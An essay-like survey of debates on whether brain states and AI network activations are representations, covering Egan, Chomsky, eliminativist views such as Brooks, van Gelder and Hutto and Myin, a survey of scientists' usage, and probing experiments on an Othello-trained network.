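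Orlandi replies that we can choose freely between Celsius and Fahrenheit, but we can't replace "it is raining" with any sentence we like. That sentence picks out whatever makes the woman take an umbrella, not whatever makes her laugh uncontrollably, and a realist will want to know why. A deflationist can answer that numbers describe temperatures well because the two share a structure, and that sentences and the causes of behaviour may share one too. On this answer, the match between sentence and cause is real, but that doesn't show that the woman's inner state has a meaning of its own.

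### Chomsky's internalism

Noam Chomsky gives content an even smaller role. An experimenter can make someone see a rotating cube by briefly flashing images, with no cube present. In a 1995 article that Egan quotes, Chomsky denies that we can meaningfully ask about the content of the viewer's internal representation. On his view, "a representation of a cube" is only a name for a kind of state, which we identify by its role in processing.

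He treats language in the same way. He studies what he calls an I-language, which is a state of the speaker's brain that other systems draw on in speaking, understanding and thinking. A linguist can describe its sounds and meanings without looking for things in the world that they refer to. In a passage that the commentary *Chomsky 1992 (part 3)* reproduces, he suggests calling all of this, meanings included, "a form of syntax". People do talk about cats and rivers, but he thinks a science of the language faculty can explain how they do it without a relation between words and things.

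Chomsky has considered the alternative, a science that treats the brain of a man thinking of cats as part of a larger system that perhaps includes something about cats. He grants that this approach might prove useful, but writes in *Chomsky 1992 (Part 4)* that he knows of "no serious candidate".

Egan agrees with him that reference and error have no place in the theory proper. But she objects that if a representation is only a state that comes between input and output in an intelligent system, far too many things will count as one. She adds that linguists set out to explain a competence, such as understanding speech, and a competence is an ability to get something right. A complete description of the mechanism wouldn't show that it was a mechanism for understanding speech, but the gloss connects it to that competence.

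One reader of Egan's summary thought that this undermined her view. If scientists have to describe what they want to explain in terms of content, he argued, then content comes first and isn't a gloss added later. Egan replied that a question can be about content even if its answer isn't. She is right that the two can differ. A chemist can explain a wine's sour taste by its acidity without supposing that acid molecules taste anything.

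### Asking what the notion is for

In *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, Richmond thinks philosophers have moved too quickly from observing that scientists explain things with representations to asking what relation representation is. These philosophers assume that the concept of representation must work by naming a special property of the brain. He proposes asking instead what the concept enables scientists to do.

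Richmond argues that describing a mechanism as representing something lets researchers use the structure of one thing as a model of another. Suppose you find an unfamiliar computer on a beach. If you think of its electrical signals as 1s and 0s, you can guess that a circuit is an AND gate and then test the guess. Richmond's other example is the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device that calculated the movements of the sun and moon. One part is a pin that slides in a slot, and researchers disagree about what it represents. In Richmond's view, they are working out which mathematical function describes the pin's motion, and the moon's uneven progress across the sky supplies a good one.

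This explains how neuroscientists can make progress without agreeing on a definition of representation. But the moon is a good model of the pin and slot because somebody built the pin and slot to match the moon's motion. If a map of a room is a good model of a rat's place cells, there should be a reason for that too.

### Why the mechanism succeeds

Animals could detect edges long before anyone described how they do it, so a gloss that theorists add afterwards can't explain their success. If content does explain it, as Shea holds, then content can't be only a gloss.

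Egan accepts that a gloss doesn't explain the success, but denies that we need content to explain it. People avoid walking into walls because their visual systems compute certain functions and because, on Earth, the results correspond to the surfaces of things. Both facts belong to the theory proper, and we can state both without mentioning content.

In 1999, Egan called content "necessary to explain" how a computation amounts to seeing, because the interpretation of the device specifies what its states vary with in normal surroundings. She now counts those facts as part of the theory, which leaves content with nothing to explain. A realist may fairly object that this is the same explanation under a different name.

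Her answer is that too many relations would qualify for the name. In a pond, the state that makes a frog snap correlates with flies, with food and with small dark moving things. Egan says that a biologist who wants to explain the frog's place in its environment will probably say the state represents a fly, while someone who studies the frog's visual system may prefer "small dark moving thing". If an experimenter flicks a lead pellet past the frog and it snaps, it has made a mistake if the content is "fly" but not if the content is "small dark moving thing", though it stays hungry in both cases.

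Once we know the facts about the pellet and what the frog's state responds to, adding the content therefore doesn't help us predict what the frog does. Shea replies that causal explanation picks out the right relation as objectively here as in any other science. Egan thinks that his way of choosing among the candidates still reflects an interest in one kind of explanation. The frog example supports her to the extent that a scientist can make all the same predictions about the frog's behaviour without settling that choice.

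### What makes one gloss better than another

Egan herself says that describing the frog's state as representing share prices would be justified only if the state tracked the market, which would require a causal connection. So the world limits which glosses are acceptable.

Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, argue that these limits also apply to the vehicles. Brain activity doesn't come already divided into vehicles, so researchers look for signals that correlate with something they can vary, such as a cue, and provisionally treat the signal as representing it. They then revise the vehicle and its content together, and may decide, for example, that the timing of a cell's firing matters rather than its rate. So Mace and Roskies doubt that anyone can be a realist about vehicles while leaving content outside the theory.

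Egan answers in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies* that researchers vary "objective determinants of content, not content itself", and that the relation between these determinants and the vehicle is part of the theory. A guess about content can help researchers find a vehicle without being part of what they find. This is a good reply, but it makes deflationism more modest than the word "gloss" suggests. Real relations rule out almost every content, and the theorist's purposes matter only in choosing among the few that remain. Orlandi thinks even this remaining choice proves little, since we may be unable to say exactly what a toad's neurons represent even though they do represent something. Similarly, nobody can say exactly where a mountain ends, but mountains are not a matter of interpretation.

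In *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, Heemskerk (2025) tries to show that some research leaves no such choice. He uses a 2017 study of monkeys by Le Chang and Doris Tsao, who described each face by 25 numbers for its shape and 25 for its appearance, such as skin texture. Each face cell in effect multiplies these numbers by its own 50 weights and adds up the results. Some cells give most weight to shape and others to appearance. Heemskerk argues that all the cells compute the same function, so only content distinguishes the two kinds of cell.

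But we can distinguish them mathematically. Suppose just two numbers described a face, 3 for shape and 2 for appearance. A cell with weights of 1 and 0 would output 3, and a cell with weights of 0 and 1 would output 2, so they compute different functions of the same pair. Heemskerk anticipates this and answers that the weights mean nothing for face recognition until we know which facial features they apply to. That is true, but Egan can include this fact in the ecological component.

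Heemskerk's argument about decoding is harder to answer. Researchers can often extract more from a cell's activity than the rest of the brain can, and he counts as content only what the rest of the brain can extract. If a toad's brain can extract only that something small and dark is moving, that is the content, whatever a biologist is interested in. Chang and Tsao could reconstruct faces from about 200 cells, but it is still a hypothesis that the monkey's brain reads the cells in the same way. Egan could reply that this relation suits people who want to know how the mechanism works, while others will want a different one. But both relations would still be real, and the argument would be over which deserves to be called content.

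### Does the mathematics need a gloss too?

Shagrir, in *On Egan’s Conception of Computation*, questions whether we can say which function a device computes without looking outside it. His example is a circuit with two inputs:

| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high means "true" | If low means "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | High | True, true → true | False, false → false |
| High, low | High | True, false → true | False, true → false |
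| Low, high | High | False, true → true | True, false → false |
| Low, low | Low | False, false → false | True, true → true |

If high means "true", the output is true when either input is, so the circuit computes OR. If low means "true", the output is true only when both inputs are, so it computes AND. Shagrir imagines the circuit connected to pressure sensors on a robot arm. If high voltages signal pressure, OR is the natural explanation of what the arm does, and if low voltages signal pressure, AND is. Since the circuit is the same in both arms, something outside it determines which explanation applies, and Shagrir suspects that this is what the voltages represent.

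A deflationist could reply that the voltages and their connections to the sensors explain the movements of both arms, and that "OR" and "AND" are glosses too. Shagrir warns that this would take the mathematics out of the theory proper. Egan already accepts that even mathematical content has a practical rationale, but she counts it as part of the theory. If it became a gloss, she would have to say that what stays the same when Marr's filter moves is a pattern of physical inputs and outputs, which more than one function may describe. Shagrir adds that people can group the physical states in more than one way, so the vehicles may face the same problem.

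Even if the finished theory leaves out content, it takes further argument to show that nothing has content. Egan says in her book that Stich and Chomsky are right in the sense that content will eventually drop out of a scientific account of our abilities. Chirimuuta, in *A “Left Sellarsian” Response to a “Right Sellarsian” Proposal*, objects that such explanations admit only causal relations from the start. If so, the absence of meaning from these explanations doesn't show that meaning is unreal.

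Egan's scientific examples also come mostly from early vision and the control of movement, where processing follows a fairly fixed course. Knoll (2015), in *The Explanatory Role of Intentional Content in Cognitive Science*, agrees that much of early perception needs no content, but argues that content is indispensable where any piece of information might change a conclusion. A woman who sees a wet pavement may conclude that it has rained, unless she remembers that someone just washed the street. Almost anything else she learns can change what leads her to believe it has rained and what she infers from that belief. A fixed causal role can identify the output of Marr's filter, but it is harder to see what, apart from its content, would make her belief the same one through all these changes.

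## Explaining cognition without representations

Egan keeps inner representations but gives their content a smaller role. Eliminativists about representation hold that scientists should explain some or all of cognition without calling any inner state a representation. They accept that brains and robots have inner states that drive behaviour, but deny that these states stand for anything, or that saying so helps explain what they do.

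### Robots without a map

Early mobile robots typically used their sensors to build a model of the room, planned a path through it and then followed the path. Spitzer (2016) explains in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* that these robots coped with carefully arranged surroundings but not with ordinary, changeable ones. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, instead built what he called "creatures", which had several layers of control. Each layer ran from sensors to motors without waiting for a central processor. In one early robot, the lowest layer used a ring of sonar sensors to steer away from anything close. A second layer chose a new random heading every ten seconds or so, and a third looked for distant places and tried to reach them.

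The robot had no map to correct if someone moved a chair, because its sonar would find the chair in the new place. Like the situated automata that Rosenschein designed in the same decade, it did not reason from a database of facts. Brooks concluded that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an explicit representation of the world or the agent's goals. He expected this to apply well beyond robots, because evolution took about three billion years to get from single cells to insects and only another 500 million to get to humans. That suggests that moving around in the world is the difficult part, but it doesn't show that the abilities that evolved later work in the same way.

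Crickets are a natural example of what Brooks had in mind. A female cricket finds a male of her own species by his song. Barbara Webb, who studies crickets by building robots that imitate them, found a mechanism for this that is much simpler than recognising the song, working out where it comes from and planning a route. Spitzer reports it from the philosopher Andy Clark's account. The tube that carries sound to the cricket's ears is tuned to her species' song, so other songs hardly affect her. Each burst of song makes her turn towards the side that responds first and walk a little way, and because the song repeats, she can keep correcting her course. Clark saw nothing here that deserved to be called an internal representation. However, the mechanism works only while the male keeps singing.

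Brooks's position was milder than the title of his best-known paper, "Intelligence without representation". A later history, also titled *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes his complaint that critics had misread him. He rejected traditional AI's representation schemes and explicit representations of goals, but he allowed "representations which are partial models of the world". So his robots are good evidence against the need for a central model, but they don't settle whether a sonar reading that makes a robot swerve represents an obstacle.

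### The steam engine governor

In 1995, the philosopher Tim van Gelder offered a different machine as a model for the mind. Steam engines of the late eighteenth century had to drive factory machinery at a steady speed, although the heat of the fire and the load on the engine kept changing. A programmer might solve this problem with a list of steps:

1. Measure the speed of the engine's flywheel.
2. Compare it with the desired speed.
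3. If they differ, calculate how far to open or close the steam valve.
4. Move the valve, and start again.

James Watt's solution has none of these steps. The flywheel turns an upright spindle, and two hinged arms with heavy balls on their ends hang from the spindle. When the spindle turns faster, the arms swing outwards and upwards. A linkage connects them to the valve, so that rising arms close it and falling arms open it. Two equations describe the whole system:

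> θ″ = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − rθ′
>
> ω′ = F(ω, load, valve opening), where the valve opening depends on θ

Here θ is the angle between the arms and the spindle, ω is the speed of the engine, n is the gearing, l is the length of an arm, g is the strength of gravity and r is the friction in the hinges. One dash means a rate of change, and two mean an acceleration. In the first equation, spinning throws the arms outwards, gravity pulls them down and friction slows them. In the second, the engine speeds up or slows down depending on its present speed, its load and how much steam the valve lets in. The equations are coupled because the engine's speed affects the arms and the arms' angle affects the engine.

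When the arms have settled, the first equation reduces to cos θ = g/(l(nω)²). Arms 30 centimetres long hang at about 34° when the spindle makes 60 turns a minute, 53° at 70 turns and 62° at 80. Suppose the spindle is making 70 turns a minute when a worker disconnects a loom. The lighter load lets the engine speed up, the arms rise, the valve closes a little and the engine slows again. The spindle settles slightly above 70 turns a minute, because the lighter load needs less steam and the arms must turn slightly faster to stay high enough to restrict it. Nothing in the governor stores a target speed or compares anything with it.

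Van Gelder denied that the angle of the governor's arms represents the engine's speed. The equations explain everything the governor does without the concept of representation. The arms take time to rise and fall, so their angle matches the speed only once they have settled. The arms and the engine also continuously determine each other's behaviour, which he thought was a subtler relationship than one thing standing for another. He suggested that cognition might also work through continuous mutual influence between brain, body and surroundings, and later described this as a hypothesis for scientists to test.

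Bechtel replied that the angle of the governor's arms does represent the flywheel's speed. The valve can't respond to the speed directly, so Watt connected it to the arms, whose angle stands in for the speed. Bechtel thought this was enough for representation, since the angle stands in for the speed and the valve uses it. Any explanation of why connecting the valve to the arms keeps the engine steady has to mention that the angle varies with the speed.

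Two of van Gelder's reasons are weak. A thermometer also takes time to settle, and we say it reads too low in the meantime. A ship's compass also influences the heading it shows, because the helmsman steers by it. His remaining point, that the equations are enough, is right, but Bechtel can answer that they don't explain what the arms are for. The same disagreement arose over the cellar pump's bit, and someone who applies Ramsey's challenge will probably regard the arms as a relay.

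One reply to van Gelder, *Embodied cognition as analog computation* (2018), argues that the debate relies too heavily on intuitions about a device as simple as the governor. It proposes using the MONIAC instead, a computer in which flowing water stands for money moving through an economy. The water changes continuously, as the governor does, yet the machine's purpose is to represent something. So explaining a system by coupled equations doesn't rule out representations. *Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (2020) describes the governor itself as having a model of the steam engine and derives equations for its "perception" and "action". If the mathematics allows even the governor to be described as having a model, then being able to describe a system this way is poor evidence that the description explains anything.

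Dynamical explanations have done well with some human behaviour. Scott Kelso asked people to wag their two index fingers, either in step or alternately. When they speeded up, the alternating pattern broke down and their fingers fell into step. One equation for the gap φ between the fingers' cycles predicts this:

> φ′ = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

In the alternating pattern, φ is 180°. A small departure ε from this changes at the rate (a − 4b)ε, so it shrinks as long as 4b is greater than a. As the fingers speed up, b falls relative to a until departures grow and the pattern collapses. The explanation doesn't need a representation of when each finger should move. But it doesn't explain how the participants understood what Kelso wanted them to do.

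### Information in the light

The psychologist James Gibson thought that perceivers rarely need inner models because the light around them contains so much information. He argued that as people move, the light changes in ways that depend lawfully on the surfaces around them, and that they pick up this information by looking around. What they perceive includes affordances, meaning what their surroundings allow them to do. Gibson offered this account as an alternative to the usual view, on which the eye receives an ambiguous image and the brain infers what caused it.

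An example from the psychologist David Lee shows how this could work. Suppose a cab 2 metres wide is 40 metres from a pedestrian and approaching at 10 metres a second. It takes up an angle of about 2/40, or 0.05 radians, in her view, and the angle is growing by 0.0125 radians a second. Dividing the first number by the second gives 4 seconds, which is when the cab will reach her. In general, for a cab of width W at distance D and speed v:

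> angle ÷ rate of growth = (W/D) ÷ (Wv/D²) = D/v

The cab's width cancels out, so to know when to step back, she only needs to respond to a ratio in the light reaching her eyes. She doesn't need to know the cab's size, distance or speed.

The philosopher Anthony Chemero combines Gibson's psychology with van Gelder's kind of mathematics, and hopes to explain cognition in general without representations. Critics object that the ratio can't move the pedestrian's legs by itself. Some state of her nervous system has to respond to it, and that state looks like a representation of the time she has left. The state can apparently be wrong, too, because if the cab is accelerating by 2 metres a second every second, the ratio still gives 4 seconds, but the cab arrives in 3.1.

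A follower of Gibson can say that the pedestrian picked up the ratio correctly, and that the ratio gives the time of arrival only when the cab's speed is constant. This is reasonable, but so is saying that she misjudged the time. Lee's ratio is a stronger argument against particular representations, such as those of the cab's distance and speed, than against representations in general.

### Covariation is not content

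The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, whose book *Radicalizing Enactivism* appeared in 2013, don't need to show that any particular mechanism works without representations. They argue that nobody has explained how the states of simple minds could have content in the first place:

1. A state has content only if there is some way the world must be for the state to be true or accurate.
2. Scientists find that brain states covary with things outside, as tree rings covary with age.
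3. Covariation alone doesn't make anything true or false.
4. So brain states don't get content by covarying with things, and a brain can't extract content from signals that have none.

Most defenders of content accept the third step and add something to covariation, usually a function that evolution or learning has given the state. Hutto and Myin agree that evolution has shaped frogs to respond to flies. But they say a frog can be good at catching flies without taking anything *to be* a fly, or food, or a small dark moving thing. They count the frog's response as directed towards the world, but not as representing how the world is.

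Hutto and Myin accept that people who use language have thoughts with content, because a community can correct its members when they get things wrong. Hipólito (2024), in *Representation Crisis*, similarly holds that representations come from being brought up in a culture and not from neural processes alone. But the first people to correct one another had no thoughts with content beforehand, so some history of shaping each other's behaviour must have been enough to produce them. If that kind of history can create a standard of correctness, we need a reason why a frog's evolution or a jay's learning can't. Hutto and Myin can reply that only public practices distinguish what a sentence means from whatever else correlates with it. Shea, however, claims to draw the same distinction for simpler systems by asking which correlation explains their success. Hutto and Myin's argument therefore works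 against anyone who relies on covariation alone, but much less well against Shea.

### Inner pictures and abilities

Philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein and Ryle object to the idea that we think with inner objects. Wittgenstein suggested that someone ordered to fetch a red flower may not need to compare flowers with a red image in her mind. If she were ordered to *imagine* a red patch, nobody would think she must first imagine one to use as a sample. If she can obey that order without a sample, perhaps she can fetch the flower without one.

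Garfield, in *Intention (Doing Away with Mental Representation)*, calls mental representation a metaphor that has outlived its usefulness. We send people photographs of children who can't be there, but we don't need a substitute when the children are in front of us. An inner substitute would also need someone inside to look at it, who might need another substitute in turn. Garfield still accepts that people have minds and beliefs, but he thinks philosophers have mistaken features of what people think about for features of something in the head.

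On this view, knowing something is being able to do certain things, such as answering questions and acting appropriately. An ability belongs to the whole person and isn't a separate object inside her. Whisky can make people drunk because it contains alcohol, but the alcohol doesn't represent drunkenness. Similarly, the ability to find the station depends on the brain, but it doesn't follow that anything in the brain represents the station's location.

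Wittgenstein went further and suggested that an ability might have nothing in the brain to match it. He imagined seeds that always grow into the kind of plant they came from, although nothing in the seeds differs from one kind to the next. We can describe such seeds, but real ones don't work that way. Memory for arbitrary facts, such as telephone numbers, can't work that way either unless the past acts directly on the present. This answers Wittgenstein's suggestion but not the comparison with whisky, because the inner states that memory needs might still have no content.

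Garfield also discusses an experiment on mental rotation. Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings of block figures and asked whether both showed the same shape. People took longer the further one figure had to be turned to match the other. Many psychologists inferred that people rotate an inner image. Garfield replies that imagining the blocks turning reuses many of the processes involved in seeing them turn, so if anything stands in for something else, these processes stand in for real seeing. This reply removes the inner picture, but the substitute seeing still has to get the shape of the turned blocks right when there are no turned blocks to see.

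### Absent and abstract things

Clark and Josefa Toribio argued in 1994 that eliminativists had chosen convenient examples. The governor is always connected to its engine, and the cricket can always hear the next burst of song. Clark and Toribio called two kinds of task "representation-hungry". In one, someone has to deal with things that are absent, don't exist or might have happened. In the other, she has to respond to a property that shows up in too many ways for a simple detector to pick up. For example, umbrellas, cars and sandwiches that belong to somebody else don't look or sound alike.

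Garfield discusses Haugeland's conditions for representation, which Clark quoted. Under these conditions, a system uses representations if it deals with features of its surroundings that aren't always present by having something else stand in for them, and if that stand-in belongs to a wider scheme of possible stand-ins. Clark found them too strict because they would exclude nerve cells that track which way a rat's head is pointing, since the head is never absent. Garfield instead concludes that if standing in for something requires its absence, the cells don't represent the head's position, and most of what scientists call representation isn't representation either.

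Infants' searches for hidden toys are a good test of whether cognition can be explained without representations when the object is absent. If an adult repeatedly hides a toy under cover A while an infant of about nine months watches, and then hides it under cover B, the infant often reaches for A after a few seconds' delay. Esther Thelen, Linda Smith and colleagues explained this without saying that infants have a faulty concept of objects. In their dynamical model, activity builds up over a range of possible reaching directions. Seeing the toy go under B adds activity for B, but this fades during the delay, while the habit left by earlier reaches still favours A. They found that infants were more likely to reach for B if someone stood them up before the toy was hidden there, which suggests that the habit depends on posture.

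This is a success for the dynamical approach, but it still relies on stand-ins. When an infant does reach for B, activity left over from seeing the toy guides her arm after the toy has disappeared, and other patterns of activity would have guided it elsewhere. That fits Haugeland's conditions closely. Something similar happened in robotics. Maja Matarić, working in Brooks's laboratory, wanted a robot called Toto to return to landmarks that it could no longer detect. She kept the layers but added a network with a node for each landmark that Toto had encountered.

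How much damage these cases do depends on how much of cognition a position covers.

| Position | What is supposed to explain behaviour | How far it rejects representations |
|---|---|---|
| Brooks | Layers that connect sensors to motors | Rejects central models and explicit goals, allows partial models |
| Van Gelder | Continuous mutual influence of brain, body and surroundings | Says that cognition could work without them, but allows them in some dynamical systems |
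| Chemero | Information in the surroundings, with dynamical models | Hopes to do without them everywhere |
| Hutto and Myin | Responses that evolution and learning have shaped | Rejects content in basic minds, accepts it in language users |
| Garfield | States that detect things and guide action | Rejects them generally, but keeps beliefs |

Hutto and Myin can accept that people think about property with representations, because property depends on language and social rules. They can treat the infant's leftover activity as an effect of the past that has no content. Chemero and Garfield have more to explain, because if they say that something in the infant stands in for the toy without representing it, they accept what Clark and Toribio argued for and reject only the word "representation", unless they also rely on Hutto and Myin's argument about content.

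### Symbols after all?

Some defenders of traditional AI argued that the new systems had never given up representations. In *Situated Action*, Vera and Simon (1993) answered a movement that claimed symbols couldn't explain quick, everyday behaviour. They call a pattern a symbol if a system can tell it apart from other patterns and use it to access something, so as to affect that thing or be affected by it. This doesn't require planning or words. For example, the sight of a cat might produce an inner symbol for the cat, which might in turn produce a symbol for stroking it.

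Vera and Simon deal well with one common argument for the movement. Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores had pointed out that a driver going round a bend doesn't think about how far to turn the steering wheel. Vera and Simon reply that symbolic theories include no general claim about which processes are conscious, so the driver's failure to notice any symbols isn't evidence against those theories. They also describe symbolic programs that perform well in complex surroundings under time pressure, which shows that a system with symbols can react quickly.

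Their conclusion that the movement's own systems are symbolic is less impressive because their definition of a symbol makes it easy to reach. They admit that a symbol for a stimulus may lead straight to a symbol for an action, much as behaviourists described stimulus and response. Even the cellar pump's bit counts as a symbol, since the circuit can distinguish 1 from 0 and uses the bit to affect the water. Brooks was rejecting central models, so he could accept that his robots had symbols in this sense without changing his account of them.

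Spitzer similarly argues that any intelligent system must get and use information about its surroundings, and that anything that conveys information is a representation of some sort, so AI researchers can't coherently abandon representations. Hutto and Myin would reject the second premise, since tree rings convey information without representing anything. But Spitzer also draws a more useful distinction, taken from Dennett, between explicit representations and tacit ones, which are built into the way a system works. She applies it to Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who argued that common sense is a skill and not a collection of facts. Someone choosing a present for a dinner party considers flowers but never thinks of twenty cans of tuna. The Dreyfuses concluded that computers could never have such common sense. That conclusion was wrong, since language models now give sensible advice about presents,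 but the models learned this without anyone writing out the facts as a list of rules.

### What scientists mean by the word

Much depends on how strictly people use the word "representation". *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (Favela and Machery, 2023) reports a survey of how researchers use it. Favela and Machery sent 14,338 invitations and advertised online. Of the 736 people who completed the survey, the analysis covered 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers, most of them in the United States. A very large majority in each group agreed that cognition involves representations.

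The participants read four short descriptions of experiments in which part of someone's brain responds to pictures of faces. They rated six ways of describing the response, on a scale from 1 ("strongly agree") to 7 ("strongly disagree"). Two were causal (the brain responds to the face or processes it). Three were about meaning (the activity represents the face, is about it or identifies it). The sixth was that the activity carries information about the face.

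| What the descriptions varied or added | Effect on neuroscientists and psychologists |
|---|---|
| The response came from one neuron or from a whole brain area | Almost none |
| The area responded only to faces, or also to houses | Psychologists were readier to say "represents" if it responded only to faces; neuroscientists showed no clear difference |
| The area merely responded to faces, or also played a part in a wider network | No detectable effect on "represents" |
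| An area that responds to faces responded once to a house | Both groups tended to reject calling this a misrepresentation |

Neuroscientists and psychologists readily accepted the causal descriptions and the one about information. Their average answer on whether the activity represented the face was close to "neither agree nor disagree", and individual answers clustered around the middle rather than splitting into two camps. Favela and Machery had predicted that scientists would treat all six descriptions alike and would be willing to talk of misrepresentation, and both predictions failed. They concluded that the concept of representation is imprecise and may not distinguish representations from natural signs such as smoke, and that scientists should therefore reform it or stop using it. In their 2022 preprint, *The Untenable Status Quo*, they had said more bluntly that researchers seem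 to use the concept in unclear and confused ways.

There are other ways to read these answers. A careful scientist who learns only that a cell fires at faces may think she can't yet say what it represents. A single response to a house may be noise, or a sign that the area was never specialised for faces. The result about the wider network is harder to dismiss, because Bechtel, Ramsey and Shea all think that whether a state is a representation depends partly on how the system uses it. But the survey described the network only briefly, and with 80 or 90 people from each discipline reading each version, it could have missed a small effect.

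In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, a commentary with the same title as the study, Richmond (2023) objects that scientific concepts are for more than sorting things into kinds. Engineers model traffic as a fluid, but they would give odd answers if asked whether traffic *is* a fluid. The survey could find the same uncertainty about a concept that was very useful in research. Eliminativism therefore doesn't follow from the survey, though, as Richmond says, this doesn't show that the concept of representation is useful. In *Commentary on Favela and Machery*, Baker complains that Favela and Machery call wide use of a word "mainstream representationalism" before anyone knows what its users are committed to. They answer in *Reply to Ben Baker* that this was their point: scientists are committed to the importance of representations without really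 knowing what the word means.

Favela and Machery have since suggested that the imprecision of "representation" may be useful. Biologists in different fields use "gene" loosely, and this may help them talk to one another. *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?* (Middlebrooks, 2025) brought the two together with three of their critics. Favela said he would still prefer to get rid of the term. Egan, in line with her view of content as a gloss, argued that neuroscientists who say "represents" mean only causal or informational relations. Machery objected that the survey participants had treated the two kinds of description differently, so they can't simply have meant the same thing by both.

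Krakauer insisted that people have real mental representations, and said that nobody who spent a week on a neurology ward would doubt it, because diseases such as Alzheimer's destroy them. But he thinks the patterns neuroscientists call representations are different and don't explain the mental kind. In *Where did real representations go*, he calls deliberate vagueness "a sad fate" for such an important concept. He also thinks scientists are more likely to say "represents" about the front of the brain than about a reflex in the spinal cord, even when they find the same sort of correlation in both. Machery pointed out that researchers could test this by analysing published papers. The philosopher Rosa Cao, also in the discussion, saw no harm in neuroscientists keeping the word as long as nobody confuses the two meanings.

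Others ask what would count as evidence for representations. Shea said that scientists discover representations and don't posit them. Drayson (2025) takes the opposite view in her title, *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*. Sprevak and Fallon's *Intro to the Symposium* summarises several papers from a recent journal issue on representation in brains and AI. In one, Kenneth Aizawa argues that scientists can infer representations as they infer other unseen states, because representations would explain the behaviour they observe. Krakauer and Ramsey reply to a different defence of neural representations. They argue that scientists gain nothing by calling a brain state a representation that they couldn't get by calling it a cause that comes between stimulus and behaviour. To show that the state is more than such a cause, they say, researchers should look at how later, higher-level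 computations use it.

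## Testing whether the internal states of AI models are representations

Krakauer and Ramsey advise looking at how later computations use a state, which is hard to do in a brain. Even Robinson and colleagues' laser activated only some of the place cells they targeted. In an artificial neural network, researchers can record every number, change any of them and rerun the network from the same starting point.

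A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers that alter them. It uses the final list to calculate how likely each possible next token is. The numbers in between are its activations. Computer scientists often call any list of activations a "representation". Philosophers use the word in a stricter sense, in which a representation can be wrong, and Harding points out in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that many explanations of what models do rely on this sense.

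To test for this kind of representation, researchers usually take three steps. First, they train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the network's activations. They compare the probe with controls to find out how much it could have learned on its own. Then they edit the activations and check whether the network's output changes as they would expect if the activations had the supposed content.

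### A board that the network never saw

The standard example is a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour several times in a game, so a list of moves shows which squares are full but doesn't directly show the colour of the disc on each one.

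In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network on 20 million randomly generated legal games of Othello. They did not give it the rules or a board. Each square was one of 60 arbitrary tokens, and the network's only task was to predict the next move. In new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Another copy, trained on about 110,000 games between human players, made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time.

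Memorizing games can't explain this. Li and colleagues also trained a network without any games that began with one particular opening move, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Still, only 0.02% of its predictions on games it had never seen were illegal moves.

### What a probe can show

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A linear probe scores each option with a weighted sum of the network's 512 activations and picks the option with the highest score. A nonlinear probe has an extra layer, so it can respond to combinations, such as one activation being high while another is low. A probe that labelled every square "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time.

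| Network | Linear probe's errors (best layer) | Nonlinear probe's errors (best layer) |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, no training | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on human games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The untrained network is the control. Even there, a probe does better than guessing, because random processing preserves some information about the moves. The moves completely determine the board, so a powerful enough probe could compute the board from them even if the network had not. But the same kind of nonlinear probe got about a quarter of the squares wrong in the untrained network, so the fall to a 1.7% error rate in the trained network must come from something the network learned.

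Other controls keep the same network but change the task. *Probes and Validity*, a set of online notes, describes a control in which researchers give each distinct word a random label. If a probe learns these labels as easily as it learns real parts of speech, it may just have memorised the words. *Conditional probing* (2021) measures what a probe finds beyond a baseline. For example, researchers can compare a probe given only the network's input with one given both the input and a later layer.

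A probe that passes such controls has found a candidate vehicle, a pattern that correlates with the board in a form that a simple decoder can read. It hasn't shown that the network uses the pattern, so it gives little support to any claim about the pattern's content. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) rightly observes that if mental representation consists of carrying information, nothing special prevents language models from representing the world. But by that standard a tree also represents its own age, because its rings carry information about it.

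Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, compare how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists handle this problem. They separate four things that people may want from a representation:

- It carries information about something.
- The information is useful for the system's goals. For a rat looking for food in a maze, the texture of the walls usually isn't.
- The information is in a usable format. The signals leaving the eye contain enough information to identify an object, but it takes a lot more processing to extract it.
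- The system actually uses it.

Many computer scientists accept the first approach. Research on whether a linear probe can read off a property concerns the middle two, and many philosophers insist on the last. Baker and colleagues don't rank these approaches, since each suits different research, but they explain what the most permissive one leaves out. Someone who puts on glasses that flip the image reaches to the left for an object on her right. Her visual system carries as much information about the object as before, so information alone can't explain her mistake as a misrepresentation.

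### Editing the board

To find out whether the network uses the pattern, Li and colleagues stopped it partway through its calculation and changed the pattern. Suppose a square holds a white disc and we want the network to proceed as if the disc were black. We adjust the activations x by small steps, each of which moves the probe's answer towards black:

> x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here L measures how far the probe's reading is from the board we want, ∂L/∂x is how L changes as each activation changes, and α is the step size. The researchers had to repeat the edit at each later layer, because the network partly restored the original disc from activations they hadn't edited.

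The researchers counted the legal moves on each edited board and took the same number of the network's most likely moves. They counted an error for every legal move missing from that set and every illegal move in it. In 1,000 cases, the network averaged 0.12 errors when they edited its activations, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. In another 1,000 cases, they chose boards that no legal game can reach, and the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

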